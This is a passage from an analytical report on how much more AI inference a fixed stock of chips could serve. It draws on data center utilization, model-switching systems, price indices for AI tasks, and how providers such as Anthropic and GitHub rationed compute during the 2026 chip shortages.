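Closing the gap between data centers may yield a similar gain. In the most efficient tenth of Google's data centers, the chips used 0.10 watt-hours per prompt, compared with 0.14 across the fleet. Google might be able to use chips as fully in its other data centers, but with a fixed stock it couldn't close any part of the gap that comes from newer chips.

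Google's best-known result is a much larger gain, a 33-fold drop in the energy used for the median prompt between May 2024 and May 2025. Elsworth and colleagues attribute a factor of 23 to better models and 1.4 to better utilization of machines. They report that emissions from sources such as hardware manufacturing fell 36-fold per prompt because each prompt needed fewer machine-hours. Machine time per prompt therefore seems to have fallen about as much as energy.

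A fleet's capacity depends on the average energy per prompt, but Google's 33-fold reduction is in the median, so it doesn't show that the fleet could serve 33 times as many users. Google calculated the average energy per prompt for each model, ranked the models by that figure and took the one that served the middle prompt. Suppose 60% of prompts go to a large model that uses 2 watt-hours per prompt and 40% to a small one that uses 0.2. The median is 2 watt-hours and the average is 1.28. If a fifth of all prompts move to the small model, the median drops tenfold, to 0.2, while the average falls only to 0.92, a factor of 1.4. Elsworth and colleagues note that a small share of prompts uses a disproportionate amount of energy, which affects the average more than the median.

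Newer chips may also have contributed. The factors of 23 and 1.4 multiply to 32, which accounts for almost all of the total gain, so any gain from new chips is probably already included in one of them. The 1.4× for utilization is the closest of these figures to what a fixed stock could gain with the same models. Much of the 23× probably came from replacing models, and Google could repeat that gain only by finding another model that improves on the current one's efficiency by as much.

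### Alibaba's rarely used models

*Aegaeon* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 779 of the models that Alibaba Cloud offers customers through its Model Studio. The least popular 94% received 1.35% of requests but occupied 17.7% of the 30,000 GPUs. Each of those models needed at least one GPU of its own, however rarely customers used it.

Loading a model only when a request arrives helps less than one might expect. Suppose 100 models each get a request every 27 seconds and take about 17 seconds to answer it. If requests arrive at random, the number of models at work at any moment is:

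active models = number of models × (1 − *e*^(−requests per second per model × seconds per request))

This comes to about 47. If chips can switch models only between requests, the operator needs roughly 47 chips, or one for every two models.

Aegaeon, a system by Xiang and colleagues, switches a chip between models in the middle of replies. A chip can write tokens faster than a user needs them, so it writes part of one reply, moves that model's KV cache out of its memory, loads another model and continues with a different user's reply. Meanwhile, the first user's screen shows the tokens already written. Xiang and colleagues cut the switching time by 97%, from up to tens of seconds to less than a second. In their tests, ten decode chips and six prefill chips served 70 models.

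In Alibaba's own service, Aegaeon cut the number of H20 chips for 47 models from 1,192 to 213, a factor of 5.6. Alibaba Cloud (2025) confirms that Model Studio uses Aegaeon's core technology. Before the change, GPU utilization ranged from 13.3% on the least busy group of chips measured to 33.9% on the busiest. Afterward, it was 48.1% over a 70-hour period. Utilization therefore rose by a factor of at most 3.6, less than the 5.6-fold reduction in chips. Larger batches could explain part of the difference, since requests for a model can collect while it waits to run. The earlier allocation may also have included many spare chips.

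The gain for the whole fleet is much smaller. If Alibaba achieved the same saving on all the GPUs that serve unpopular models, which make up 17.7% of its fleet, it would free about 14.5% of the fleet. Using those chips for popular models would let it serve 1.18 times as many requests for those models. A company that serves only a few models, all heavily used, would gain even less.

The gain also depends on users tolerating some delay. Xiang and colleagues normally allowed 10 seconds for the first token and 0.1 seconds for each later one. When they tightened these limits to 2 seconds and 0.02 seconds, Aegaeon no longer beat MuxServe, an older system that keeps two models in a chip's memory at once.

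Nvidia's test of GPU sharing shows why the number of users is a poor measure of efficiency gains. On 32 B200 chips, adding two smaller models to the chips that served Llama 3.1 8B raised the number of simultaneous users from 3,000 to 9,190, but throughput rose only from about 201,000 to 354,000 tokens per second. In another part of the test, splitting each chip among four copies of the small model Phi-4 Mini let 72% more users receive their first token within a second but lowered peak throughput by 15%.

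### Decagon's scheduled work

The largest gain that an operator reported in 2026 came from a large scheduled job at Decagon, which sells AI agents for customer service. The job's requests arrive in bursts and only have to finish within a set period. *How we made one of our largest inference workloads 4.7× more GPU-efficient* (Liu, 2026) describes how the company raised the number of tokens processed per GPU-hour, counting every hour it paid for, including startup and idle time.

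It made four changes:

- It moved to GPUs with more memory, which allowed larger batches.
- It separated prefill from decode. The first attempts brought little, and some larger setups were slower. In one case the chips had switched to an ordinary network connection without anyone noticing.
- It put waiting requests in a shared queue. Before, the chips already running accepted a whole burst, and chips that started later couldn't take over any of it.
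- It copied model files to new machines earlier, which cut the median startup time nearly in half.

Liu doesn't say how much each change contributed. The first replaced the hardware, so a fixed stock of chips couldn't get the full 4.7×, although the shared queue and faster startup would help on any chip. Decagon's baseline was a conventional system that adds chips when traffic rises. Bursts are the hardest case for such a system because the new chips arrive after a queue has formed. A fleet with steady traffic loses less time waiting for new chips and would gain less.

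### Where the 95% figure comes from

In April 2026, Cast AI (2026) reported an average GPU utilization of 5%. The data cover customers of Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds from January 2025 to April 2026, and come from Kubernetes, a widely used program for running software on groups of machines called clusters. Knowles (2026), in *Cast AI report finds 5% GPU use in Kubernetes clusters*, gives the sample as 23,000 clusters.

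Techzine then reported the 5% average utilization as unused capacity, under the headline *95% of GPU capacity goes unused in Kubernetes clusters*. By June, the figure had probably also inspired the title of an opinion piece, *Why 95% of enterprise GPUs sit idle* (Sherman, 2026). That title omits Kubernetes and describes low average utilization as idle chips.

A company with 100 GPUs has an average utilization of 5% if each GPU works 72 minutes a day, or if five always work and 95 never do. In the second case it could give up 95 GPUs, but in the first it may need all 100 at the same moment. Cast AI did find that utilization varies widely within a day and between weekdays and weekends.

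The sample is also unusual. Cast AI sells software that reduces waste in Kubernetes clusters, and it measured these clusters before their owners turned on its automation. Companies that go to such a vendor may waste more than others. The sample is probably a poor guide to the fleets that large AI developers use to serve their models. It also includes organizations that use GPUs for other purposes or own cheap, old ones.

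Cast AI has a commercial interest in reporting low utilization, though that doesn't make the measurement wrong. Its use of "utilization" in two senses is a bigger problem. In its example of a customer that turned on GPU sharing, utilization rises from about 100% to between 200 and 300%. A chip can't be busy 300% of the time, so this figure must compare the number of GPUs that programs request with the number that exist. A GPU at 100% by that measure could still be busy only 5% of the time.

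The report has evidence that customers can do better. One cluster of 136 H200s sustained 49%, nearly ten times the average. ALLEN Digital, an education company, cut its costs by 30 to 40% by letting seven models share GPUs instead of running them on dedicated ones. Neither example shows what a typical customer could achieve. The 49% cluster, for instance, may have had steadier work.

Even if the 5% figure is accurate, the chips are scattered among thousands of companies' accounts, and a cloud provider can rent an idle GPU to someone else only after the customer releases it. Cast AI observes that customers hold on to GPUs because they fear they won't get them back. A cap on chips would strengthen that fear but also raise the price of keeping an idle chip, so it is unclear whether hoarding would grow or shrink.

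### How much idle time an operator can recover

Daily peaks in demand are the most regular source of spare capacity, because an operator needs enough chips for its busiest hour but doesn't need them all the rest of the day. At DeepSeek's ratio of average to peak load, filling every hour to the peak level would serve 23% more inference. A service for office workers in one country might have an average load of only half its peak, and the gain there could reach 2×.

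Filling those hours requires work that can wait, such as Decagon's scheduled job. DeepSeek offered discounts at night to move some demand to those hours. Operators can also use the spare capacity for their own research. *ROSE* (2026) proposes using serving GPUs for the part of reinforcement learning in which a model generates attempts at a task. This keeps chips busy, but it doesn't serve more users unless it frees chips elsewhere.

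The reserve for failures is harder to use. To survive the loss of one of three equal sites, an operator can use only two-thirds of each site's capacity at the peak. With six sites, it can use five-sixths. The operator may run work on the reserve only if it can interrupt that work at once, which excludes requests from ordinary users.

If the peak may fill five-sixths of the chips and the average is 82% of the peak, these limits together mean that users keep the chips busy 68% of the time. Filling all the remaining time would multiply the work served by nearly 1.5. The operator would need a third of all its work to come from customers who can wait, and it would have to accept that their jobs stop whenever a site fails.

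Laws and contracts that keep data in its own region prevent operators from using one continent's idle chips to serve another's peak. Suppose Europe and America each need 100 chips at their own peak and 40 at the other's. Together they need 140 chips if requests can cross the Atlantic, but 200 if every request has to stay in its own region. The operator then has to hold 60 more chips, though it can use them for local work in the quiet hours.

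When operators can choose where requests run, better planning lets the same chips serve more of them. *SageServe* (2025) describes a system that forecasts traffic by region, routes requests between regions and starts or stops copies of each model ahead of time. On a week of real traffic with more than 10 million requests, it used 25% fewer GPU-hours, equivalent to serving 1.33× as many requests per GPU-hour. Urgent requests shared chips with requests that could wait, so this figure includes some of the gain from moving work to quiet hours.

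The last limit is how fast operators promise to respond. Requests arrive at random, so an operator that promises a first token within a second must always have spare capacity on some chips. It also can't wait for a new chip to load a model. Under a binding cap on chips, the operator could relax these promises, and a smaller share of capacity would sit idle because requests would always be waiting.

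These measurements suggest that a large provider with a few popular models could gain perhaps 1.2 to 1.5× by using idle time. Cloud customers with dedicated GPUs may have far more idle time, but nobody has measured how much of it they could use.

### Moving chips from research to customers

Developers could serve more users by shifting compute from research and training to inference. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between inference and research and training combined. In 2024, a larger share had gone to research and training. Moving all its compute to inference would have doubled what OpenAI could serve in 2025, and moving half of the research and training compute would have increased it by half. Anthropic could gain more, because less than a third of its compute bill went to serving customers in the first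 half of 2026.

The same chips can usually do both training and inference, as DeepSeek's nightly switch shows, but not equally well. Epoch AI counts compute in H100 equivalents, based on peak arithmetic, while decode depends mostly on memory bandwidth. If a developer serves customers on older chips and keeps the newest racks for training, inference capacity will rise by less than the shares of compute suggest.

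Leading developers could switch compute from research and training to inference, but this would free only a modest share of the world's capacity. Epoch AI's median estimates for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI add up to 6.1 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the operational world total at about 16 million, so the five had about 38% of it. If all of them split their compute as OpenAI did, their research and training used about a fifth of the world's capacity.

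Much of the remaining capacity serves other purposes. Google says about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which includes Gemini for companies as well as outside customers. Outside estimates suggest that Meta used about half of its compute in mid-2025 for recommendation systems, which choose the posts and ads people see. Moving those chips to language models would take capacity away from their current users, and Meta would lose advertising revenue.

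Reducing research also reduces later efficiency gains. Better models accounted for most of the fall in Google's energy per prompt, and developing them took compute. According to Epoch AI, most of OpenAI's research and training compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs, so cutting that compute would mainly reduce the work that finds improvements.

Moving chips from research to inference lets a developer serve more now but slows later efficiency gains. Suppose a developer splits its chips evenly between the two, and each year its research doubles the work an inference chip can do. If it moves half of its research chips to inference, it immediately serves 1.5 times as much. If research then progresses at half the speed, efficiency doubles only every two years. After about 14 months, the developer would serve no more than if it had not moved the chips, and after two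 years it would serve a quarter less. Research might slow by less than half, since developers would drop the least promising experiments first, and the break-even point would then come later.

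## What falling prices reveal about efficiency

Few operators publish efficiency measurements as detailed as DeepSeek's or Google's. Methods such as batching also make it hard to tell how much hardware a request uses, as Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues explain in a post on their early results. Researchers therefore often estimate efficiency from prices, which should roughly follow costs if providers compete.

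The price of a task depends on four things:

price per task = cost of a chip-hour ÷ tokens per chip-hour × tokens per task × markup

Suppose the cost of a chip-hour falls 1.5-fold, each chip generates twice as many tokens per hour, each task takes half as many tokens, and the markup (price divided by cost) halves. The price per task then falls 12-fold, but a fixed stock of chips can do only four times as much work, or twice as much if the extra tokens per hour come from newer chips.

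### The cheapest way to reach a score

Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks of math, science and games of skill. Since 2023, that cost has fallen by about 47% per quarter. At that rate, it falls to about 8% of its starting level in a year (0.53⁴), a 13-fold drop.

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) gives an extreme example. In January 2025, an OpenAI o3 model could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, for 30 cents per question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for 0.04 cents per question, a 725-fold drop. The price fell by a factor of more than 80 per year, about six times the average rate.

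How fast costs fall depends on the test. They fell 16 to 19× per year in math but 7 to 10× in games. On FrontierMath, a set of difficult math problems, costs changed little between 2025 and 2026 and then dropped sharply in mid-2026, according to TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026).

The cost of reaching a given score also falls more slowly as time passes after a model first reaches it. The cost falls 75× per year at first, but only 4.7× per year two years later. One possible reason, Roodman and Bye suggest, is that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance before competition and better technology bring the price down. Any part of the fall that comes from a shrinking premium doesn't let the same chips serve more inference.

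An older and much less precise estimate, published by Epoch AI in 2025, had prices falling by 9 to 900× per year, depending on the performance level. It used the price per token, which doesn't account for how many tokens a model needs.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, also measured the cost of a whole benchmark. They took archived prices from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, always using the cheapest provider, and multiplied them by the number of tokens each model had used in Epoch AI's tests. With data from April 2024 to November 2025, they fitted this equation:

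log(cost of running the benchmark) = *a* + *b* × log(score ÷ (1 − score)) + *c* × years

The term with *b* accounts for the higher cost of better models, so the cost of a fixed score falls by a factor of *e*^(−*c*) each year. In their main analysis, Gundlach and colleagues excluded any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and cost. The cost fell by a factor of 5.3 per year on GPQA Diamond and 11.7 on competition math. It fell by a factor of 4.7 per year on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, but with only 13 data points, the 90% interval ran from an increase to a 32× fall.

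### The average price of a token

In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) built a price index for the whole market from 21,024 posted prices. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the per-token prices of models that stayed on sale fell by only about 7% a year (0.07 in natural logarithms).

To adjust for quality, Zhu combined scores on 64 benchmarks into one capability scale and estimated how price rises with capability. At equal capability, prices fell by 40% a year (0.51 in logs), with a 95% interval from 10 to 59%. But the average posted price rose by about 7% a year. The whole quality-adjusted fall came from new models that were more capable than the old ones but cost about the same.

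The fall was also uneven. Half of it came in February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data. From January to July 2026, the index didn't fall.

Zhu's first version, from August, reported a faster fall of 0.73 a year, which would halve prices annually. It included August 2026, the only month whose prices came from live web pages instead of archived ones. For models with prices in both July and August, the median change was zero, so the index had dropped mainly because the source had changed. The November version only includes prices through July.

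### Three answers from one market

An invented market shows how such different figures can all be correct. In January, only model A is on sale. It costs $10 per million tokens and uses 3,000 tokens per test question, so each question costs 3 cents. By December, models B and C are also on sale. B is more capable than A, and C is a small model that is as capable as A. B costs $10 per million tokens. If its extra capability normally makes a model 1.5 times as expensive, that price is equivalent to $6.67 for a model as capable as A.

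| Model in December | Price per million tokens | Price adjusted to A's capability | Tokens per question | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $9.50 | $9.50 | 3,000 | 2.85 cents |
| B | $10.00 | $6.67 | 3,000 | 3 cents |
| C | $2.00 | $2.00 | 1,500 | 0.3 cents |

A's own price fell by a factor of 1.05. The geometric average of the three adjusted prices is $5.02, about half of January's $10. The cheapest way to answer a question as well as A does costs 0.3 cents, a tenth of what it did in January.

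The real estimates differ in the same way:

| Study | What it follows | Yearly fall in logs | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu | Token prices of unchanged models | 0.07 | 1.07× |
| Zhu | Average token price at equal capability | 0.51 | 1.7× |
| Zhu | Lowest token price among highly capable models | 0.84 | 2.3× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of a fixed GPQA Diamond score | 1.67 | 5.3× |
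| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of a fixed competition-math score | 2.46 | 11.7× |
| Roodman | Lowest cost of a fixed score, five benchmarks | 2.56 | 13× |

Following the cheapest capable model instead of the average raises Zhu's factor from 1.7× to 2.3×, which explains only part of the gap to Roodman's 13×. The rest may come from changes in the number of tokens per question, the different periods, and the choice of models and tests. That choice can change the result greatly. For 56 models with usage data from 2025, prices fell 7× a year after a similar adjustment for capability, or 22× when Zhu weighted each model by the tokens it had processed.

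### Price per token and price per task

A model with a low price per token can still be expensive to use. If a model costs $2 per million tokens and needs 10,000 tokens for a task, the task costs 2 cents. With a model that costs $5 per million tokens but needs only 2,000, the same task costs 1 cent. Gundlach and colleagues note that reasoning models in particular can be cheap per token but costly overall. Price per task is also a better guide to capacity than price per token, because a model that needs fewer tokens for the same result frees chip time.

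Zhu tried to build a per-task price index but couldn't establish whether prices had fallen, mainly because Artificial Analysis had counted each model's tokens only once, in the summer of 2026, and Zhu had to use that count for all earlier months. One version of the index rose by 0.31 a year in logs, with an interval from −0.61 to 1.45, and another fell by 0.48, with a similarly wide interval. Zhu initially presented a per-task result but has since withdrawn it. The data also cover only 14 of the 87 models that set Roodman's record-low costs, so they can't be used to test the 13× figure.

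Other data show that the cost per task has fallen steeply for at least some levels of performance. CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, which uses Artificial Analysis' cost figures, reports that reaching one level of Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index cost $1.22 per task in February 2026 and $0.022 in August. This 56× fall happened over almost the same months in which Zhu's per-token index stayed flat. The two results are compatible because one cheap new model is enough to lower the minimum cost but hardly changes the average price of hundreds of models.

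Fortune (2026) reports data from Ramp, a corporate spending platform, showing that the average price American businesses actually paid per million tokens fell from $1.15 in March to $0.68 in September. Some of that drop probably reflects a change in what they bought, because the most advanced models' share of usage fell from about 53% to 45% between early August and September. A larger share of cached input would also lower the average price without any new efficiency.

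Even the cost of a benchmark question leaves out much of the cost of real work. In a comment on Roodman and Bye's article, a reader, Mira, argues that finished work also requires retries, checking and human approval, and expects the price of finished work to fall much more slowly than 13× per year. Retries and automatic checks use chip time, so if a cheap model needs more of them, the amount of finished work the fleet can do rises less than the benchmark price suggests.

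### Removing competition and cheaper chips

Gundlach and colleagues tried to isolate what they call algorithmic progress, meaning everything except competition and hardware. It includes better training, distillation, mixtures of experts, quantization and better serving software.

They first restricted the data to open models. Any company can run an open model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of the chips. A closed model has only one developer, which may charge far more than its costs and then cut the price when a rival appears. To remove the effect of cheaper hardware, they then multiplied the yearly factor by 0.7, assuming that the cost of a fixed amount of computation falls by 30% a year.

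| Step | GPQA Diamond | Competition math |
|---|---|---|
| All models that improved on earlier ones | 5.3× | 11.7× |
| Open models only | 4.6× | 4.7× |
| After removing cheaper hardware | 3.2× | 3.3× |

The first step removes a factor of 1.2 on one test and 2.5 on the other. Competition may have affected the two tests differently, but with so few models the difference could also be due to chance. Too few open models had SWE-bench results to repeat the calculation for software.

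The hardware figure is also slightly uncertain. It comes from an Epoch AI page titled *Performance per dollar improves around 30% each year*. A 30% improvement in performance per dollar lowers the cost of computation by only 23%, so the right step would be to divide by 1.3, which would give about 3.5× on GPQA Diamond.

The team's earlier post removed the effect of hardware differently, by comparing the prices of old and new open models at about the same time in 2025, when providers were running both on current chips. The regressions gave a price decline of about 3 to 4× per year, and following the cheapest model at each quality level gave about 12×. Providers could also use current serving software for the old models, so this comparison mostly leaves out software improvements and suggests that much of the threefold progress came from better models. The post also found that input prices were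 falling almost twice as fast as output prices, so services with long inputs may have gained more.

Roodman and Bye's figures offer a rough check. If early premiums are gone after two years, the price fall from then on should be close to Gundlach and colleagues' figure for open models, and at 4.7× per year it is. Removing 30% for hardware would again leave about 3.3×. But Roodman and Bye's rate comes from a longer period and different benchmarks, so the close match may be partly luck.

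### How reliable the threefold estimate is

Changes in the prices of open models may still partly reflect changes in margins. A provider with idle chips can sell below its full cost, and one with a fast service can charge more. For example, if a provider's price falls from 1.5 to 1.1 times its cost in a year, a 3× efficiency gain would look like a 4.1× gain if judged by price alone.

Prices can also understate efficiency gains, because an operator that serves an old model more efficiently can keep the savings as margin. Closed developers rarely change the price of an existing model, and Gundlach and colleagues found only one such change in their data. Zhu's prices for unchanged models fell by only 7% a year, while throughput for DeepSeek-R1 on the GB300 nearly tripled in half a year in MLPerf. The 7% is therefore a poor estimate of how fast serving software improves.

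Subsidies create a similar problem. Nils H. Lehr, another reader of Roodman and Bye's article, points out that investors allow AI companies to sell at a loss. A subsidy that covered the same share of the cost every year wouldn't affect the yearly rate of price decline. But if customers paid 80% of the cost one year and 40% the next, the price would halve without any gain in efficiency.

Developers may also train their models on the test questions or on similar material. Zhu looked for benchmarks that seemed unusually easy or hard for models from particular years, and found signs of this in six of the nine that could be checked. Excluding those six hardly changed the ranking of models, but it reduced the yearly fall from 2.4× to 1.5× (0.89 to 0.38 in logs) in the version that takes the capability estimates at face value. In Zhu's main version, the reduction was smaller and could be due to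 chance. Methods that select the cheapest model at a given score are especially vulnerable to this problem, because they tend to pick small models whose scores overstate their ability.

The threefold estimate also rests on a small sample of 35 price points for GPQA Diamond and 30 for competition math, collected over 19 months. The regression treats these points as independent, but a model whose price changed can appear more than once, so the published intervals may be too narrow.

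The 90% interval for the GPQA Diamond estimate runs from 1.54× to 6.75× per year. Over two years of steady progress, that would compound to between 2.4× and 46×. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses this estimate in a model of AI research and notes that estimates of the rate of efficiency progress differ by an order of magnitude across sources.

The 30% correction may also understate how much of the price fall came from newer chips. A data page listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that the world's capacity for agentic inference grew 4.6× in a year, while its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6×. New racks improved memory and the links between chips as well as arithmetic speed, so inference capacity per unit of arithmetic rose by about 1.8×. If the cost of inference hardware had fallen by a further 1.8×, the 3.2× would shrink to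 1.8×. This adjustment is probably too large for Gundlach and colleagues' data, which cover an earlier period and mostly short questions, but it matters for a fleet that serves agents.

### What a fixed stock could keep

Cheaper hardware adds capacity only when people buy more chips, and lower markups add none. By Gundlach and colleagues' estimates, the price of reaching a given score falls 5.3× a year on GPQA Diamond and 11.7× a year on competition math, but the output of a fixed stock of chips could grow only 3.2× and 3.3× a year. After two years at these rates, a given math score would be about 136 times cheaper to reach, but the same chips could produce only about 11 times as many answers of that quality.

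Operators would have to keep switching to the most efficient new models to gain that much. When Gundlach and colleagues included all open models, prices on GPQA Diamond fell only 1.2× a year. After the hardware correction, the figure was 0.85×, which would mean that efficiency got worse, though the interval allows for a gain of up to 1.7×. On competition math, the corrected figure was 1.9×. This gap between typical and record-setting models is consistent with the similar gap between the energy measurements and the densing law.

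Users would also have to accept a fixed level of quality. Over the same period, the cost of running the best-scoring model on each benchmark rose by 3 to 18× per year, because the top models became larger and reasoned for longer. Users who always want the best model would limit the fleet's total gain, which could disappear if that model keeps getting more expensive to run.

The threefold figure can't be multiplied by the gains from quantization, smaller models or better serving software, because it already includes them. It is also a rate of progress, not an amount of improvement already available to operators when the stock of chips stops growing. Continuing at that rate would require new models, and developing them takes chips that could otherwise serve customers.

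Prices would be a worse guide to efficiency once a cap began to limit supply. Customers would then be competing for scarce capacity, so providers could raise prices even as each chip served more customers.

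## What providers did when chips ran short

Two recent shortages show which measures AI companies choose first when they can't get all the chips they want. In 2026, American providers ran short because demand grew faster than they had planned for. Chinese developers have had to work around US export controls on advanced AI chips since October 2022. These cases don't show how much more companies could serve if no new chips were coming, because neither group had a fixed stock. Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. For much of the time, Chinese developers could still buy weaker Nvidia chips or rent better ones abroad.

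### Quotas and closed sign-ups

Anthropic began rationing in March 2026. In a blog post that month, Alderson lists three changes to Claude Code, the company's coding agent: the Opus 4.6 model put less effort into each answer by default, three older models temporarily disappeared, and the program stopped suggesting prompts. Anthropic's chatbot had been available 98.92% of the time over the previous 30 days, so it was down for nearly eight hours.

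Later that month, some heavy users reached their five-hour limits within 20 minutes, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*. Anthropic told subscribers that they would reach their limits faster during peak hours, and it stopped some outside tools, such as OpenClaw, from drawing on flat-rate subscriptions. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, later explained that the company had planned for tenfold growth but had seen closer to 80-fold growth in revenue and usage. Amodei didn't specify the period in the remark, which Gergely quotes in *The Pulse*.

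A peak-hour quota gets more out of the same chips by moving work to quiet hours, but those hours soon fill up. Suppose a fleet can do 100 units of work by day and 100 by night, while users want 130 by day and 50 by night. If a quota moves 30 units to the night, the fleet can serve everyone. But total demand is then 180 units out of a capacity of 200, so if it grows by more than about 11%, some of it will go unserved however the work is scheduled. Alderson makes the same argument in a later post and expects providers to end up raising prices.

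GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary, sells access to coding models through its Copilot plans. On April 20, GitHub (2026) paused new sign-ups for its Student, Pro and Pro+ plans and tightened usage limits. People could still join the free plan, and existing customers could upgrade. GitHub also removed Anthropic's Opus models from the cheaper Pro plan. It said that long-running parallel agents used far more compute than it had designed the plans to support, and that a handful of requests could cost more than the plan's price. The measures therefore protected GitHub from both losses and overload, and it is unclear which mattered more.

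GitHub's weekly limit counts tokens and weights them by model. A model with a multiplier of 5 uses up the limit five times as fast as one with a multiplier of 1. Customers who reached the limit but still had premium requests left could continue only if they let GitHub choose the model.

These measures reduce the load on the chips in different ways:

| Measure | Provider | Effect on the chips |
|---|---|---|
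| Less effort by default | Anthropic | Fewer tokens per answer |
| Removing older models | Anthropic | Probably fuller batches for the remaining models |
| Tighter limits at peak hours | Anthropic | Work moves to quiet hours or goes undone |
| Blocking outside tools from flat-rate plans | Anthropic | Heavy users pay per token or stop |
| Pausing sign-ups | GitHub | Fewer new users |
| Largest models only in the expensive plan | GitHub | More work for smaller models |

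The first two measures can raise efficiency as well as ration use. If Claude Code solves a task equally well with less effort, the chips do more useful work per token, but if the answer is worse, the provider has saved compute by lowering the quality of what the user gets.

Rationing also gives customers a reason to avoid waste. With a flat-rate subscription, a user pays nothing extra for giving a simple question to the largest model. In an interview with Scientific American, the AI policy researcher Lennart Heim compared this to asking Einstein how to open a bottle of wine. GitHub advised customers near their limits to use smaller models for simple tasks, plan before starting and run fewer agents in parallel. So some of the efficiency gains still available in 2026 depended on how people used the models, and better serving software couldn't have achieved them.

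### OpenAI and the large cloud companies

OpenAI at first used Anthropic's shortage to compete. When Anthropic capped peak usage, OpenAI said it would double its own limits, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). Heim attributes this to OpenAI having more compute.

OpenAI began closing its video generator, Sora, as its coding assistant, Codex, reached four million developers a week. Alderson thinks it highly likely that OpenAI closed Sora to free up compute, but presents this as a rumor. OpenAI also dropped a five-hour usage limit during the summer and restored it in late August for ChatGPT Plus customers using Codex and Work, according to The AI Downside's *'Brought to You in 5-Hour Increments'* (2026). That article relies largely on users' complaints.

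The large cloud companies responded mainly by buying more chips. In April, Axios put their expected capital spending for the year at nearly $700 billion. Google also rents chips from Elon Musk's SpaceX for $920 million a month under a contract through June 2029, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *马斯克再谈SpaceX算力对外租赁，嘲讽对手是“伪超大规模厂商”* (2026).

Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply compute to Anthropic and compete with it. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic warns in the prospectus for its stock market listing that these suppliers could put their own needs first. In a worse shortage, a developer without its own chips could lose capacity even if the total stock stayed the same.

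### What ended Anthropic's peak-hour limits

On May 6, Anthropic announced that it would rent all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data center, which has more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs. The same day, it doubled Claude Code's five-hour limits for most paying customers and ended the peak-hour reduction for Pro and Max subscribers. In its announcement, Anthropic attributed these changes to this and other recent deals and did not mention any efficiency gain. Axios' *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX* (2026) links the earlier rate caps and a shift to usage-based pricing to Anthropic's difficulty meeting developers' needs.

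GitHub began reopening sign-ups on June 17. Customers who exceeded their plan could now upgrade or pay for extra usage, according to *Copilot individual plan sign-ups are reopening* (2026). GitHub didn't say whether it had more capacity by then, but charging for extra usage would have reduced the losses from heavy users either way.

Anthropic began its efficiency work long before the shortage. According to Forlini, the company's prospectus describes software that assigns work to different kinds of chips across several cloud providers and that took "years of significant investment to build". A source told Axios that Anthropic also schedules training around peak hours.

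Anthropic relied heavily on buying capacity in the third quarter. Its compute spending rose almost 80%, from $5.6 billion in the second quarter to nearly $10 billion, while revenue rose 47%. About half of the spending, $5.0 billion, was for short-term contracts. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the amended prospectus as saying that these cost "significantly more" than multi-year contracts. This expensive compute was the main reason for an operating loss of $567 million, along with $2.0 billion in charges for a program that matches employees' donations.

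If a third of the $10 billion went to serving customers, software that raised throughput by 20% would have saved about $0.5 billion in the quarter. Anthropic therefore had a strong incentive to look for efficiency gains, yet it still paid a premium for chips. Either the remaining gains were small compared with the growth in demand, or they would have taken too long to achieve. The accounts don't show which, and some of the new compute went to research rather than to serving customers.

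### Who paid higher prices

In the spring, Heim observed that AI companies preferred limiting usage to raising prices, so that everyone could keep using their products. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that lower prices for new model versions and contractual discounts later reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Heavy users could still pay more, because usage-based pricing charged them for work that a flat rate had covered.

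The shortage raised prices for companies that rent chips. From late August to late November, rents for Nvidia's B200 rose 48% while Anthropic's token prices fell 49%, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. If Anthropic had paid those rents and kept the same margin, each chip-hour would have needed to produce about 2.9 times as many tokens (1.48 ÷ 0.51).

That is probably well above its real efficiency gain. About half of its compute spending in the third quarter was under multi-year contracts, which needn't follow the rental market. Its adjusted operating margin also fell from 19% in the second quarter to 15% in the third. If the 49% fall is in the average price customers paid, a shift to cheaper models or more cached input would have contributed to it.

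### Signs of easing in November

By late November, the market for rented chips was weakening. Parekh, citing SemiAnalysis, reports that SpaceX had cut the hourly rent for small clusters of Blackwell chips from about $15 to between $10 and $12. Rents for the B300 had fallen 24% since mid-October. Anthropic had decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 older H200s, which SpaceX was offering to others at about $5 an hour, 23% below the market rate.

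JPMorgan estimated in June that shipments of AI chips would rise from 16.3 million in 2026 to 23.3 million in 2027. Demand had also become less urgent for at least one large customer, Anthropic, whose quarterly revenue growth slowed from 144% to 47%. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) attributes the slowdown mainly to stronger rivals and users' dislike of several new Claude models. Seasonal patterns may also have contributed. Better efficiency could also have let Anthropic give up its H200s, but so could a switch to newer chips.

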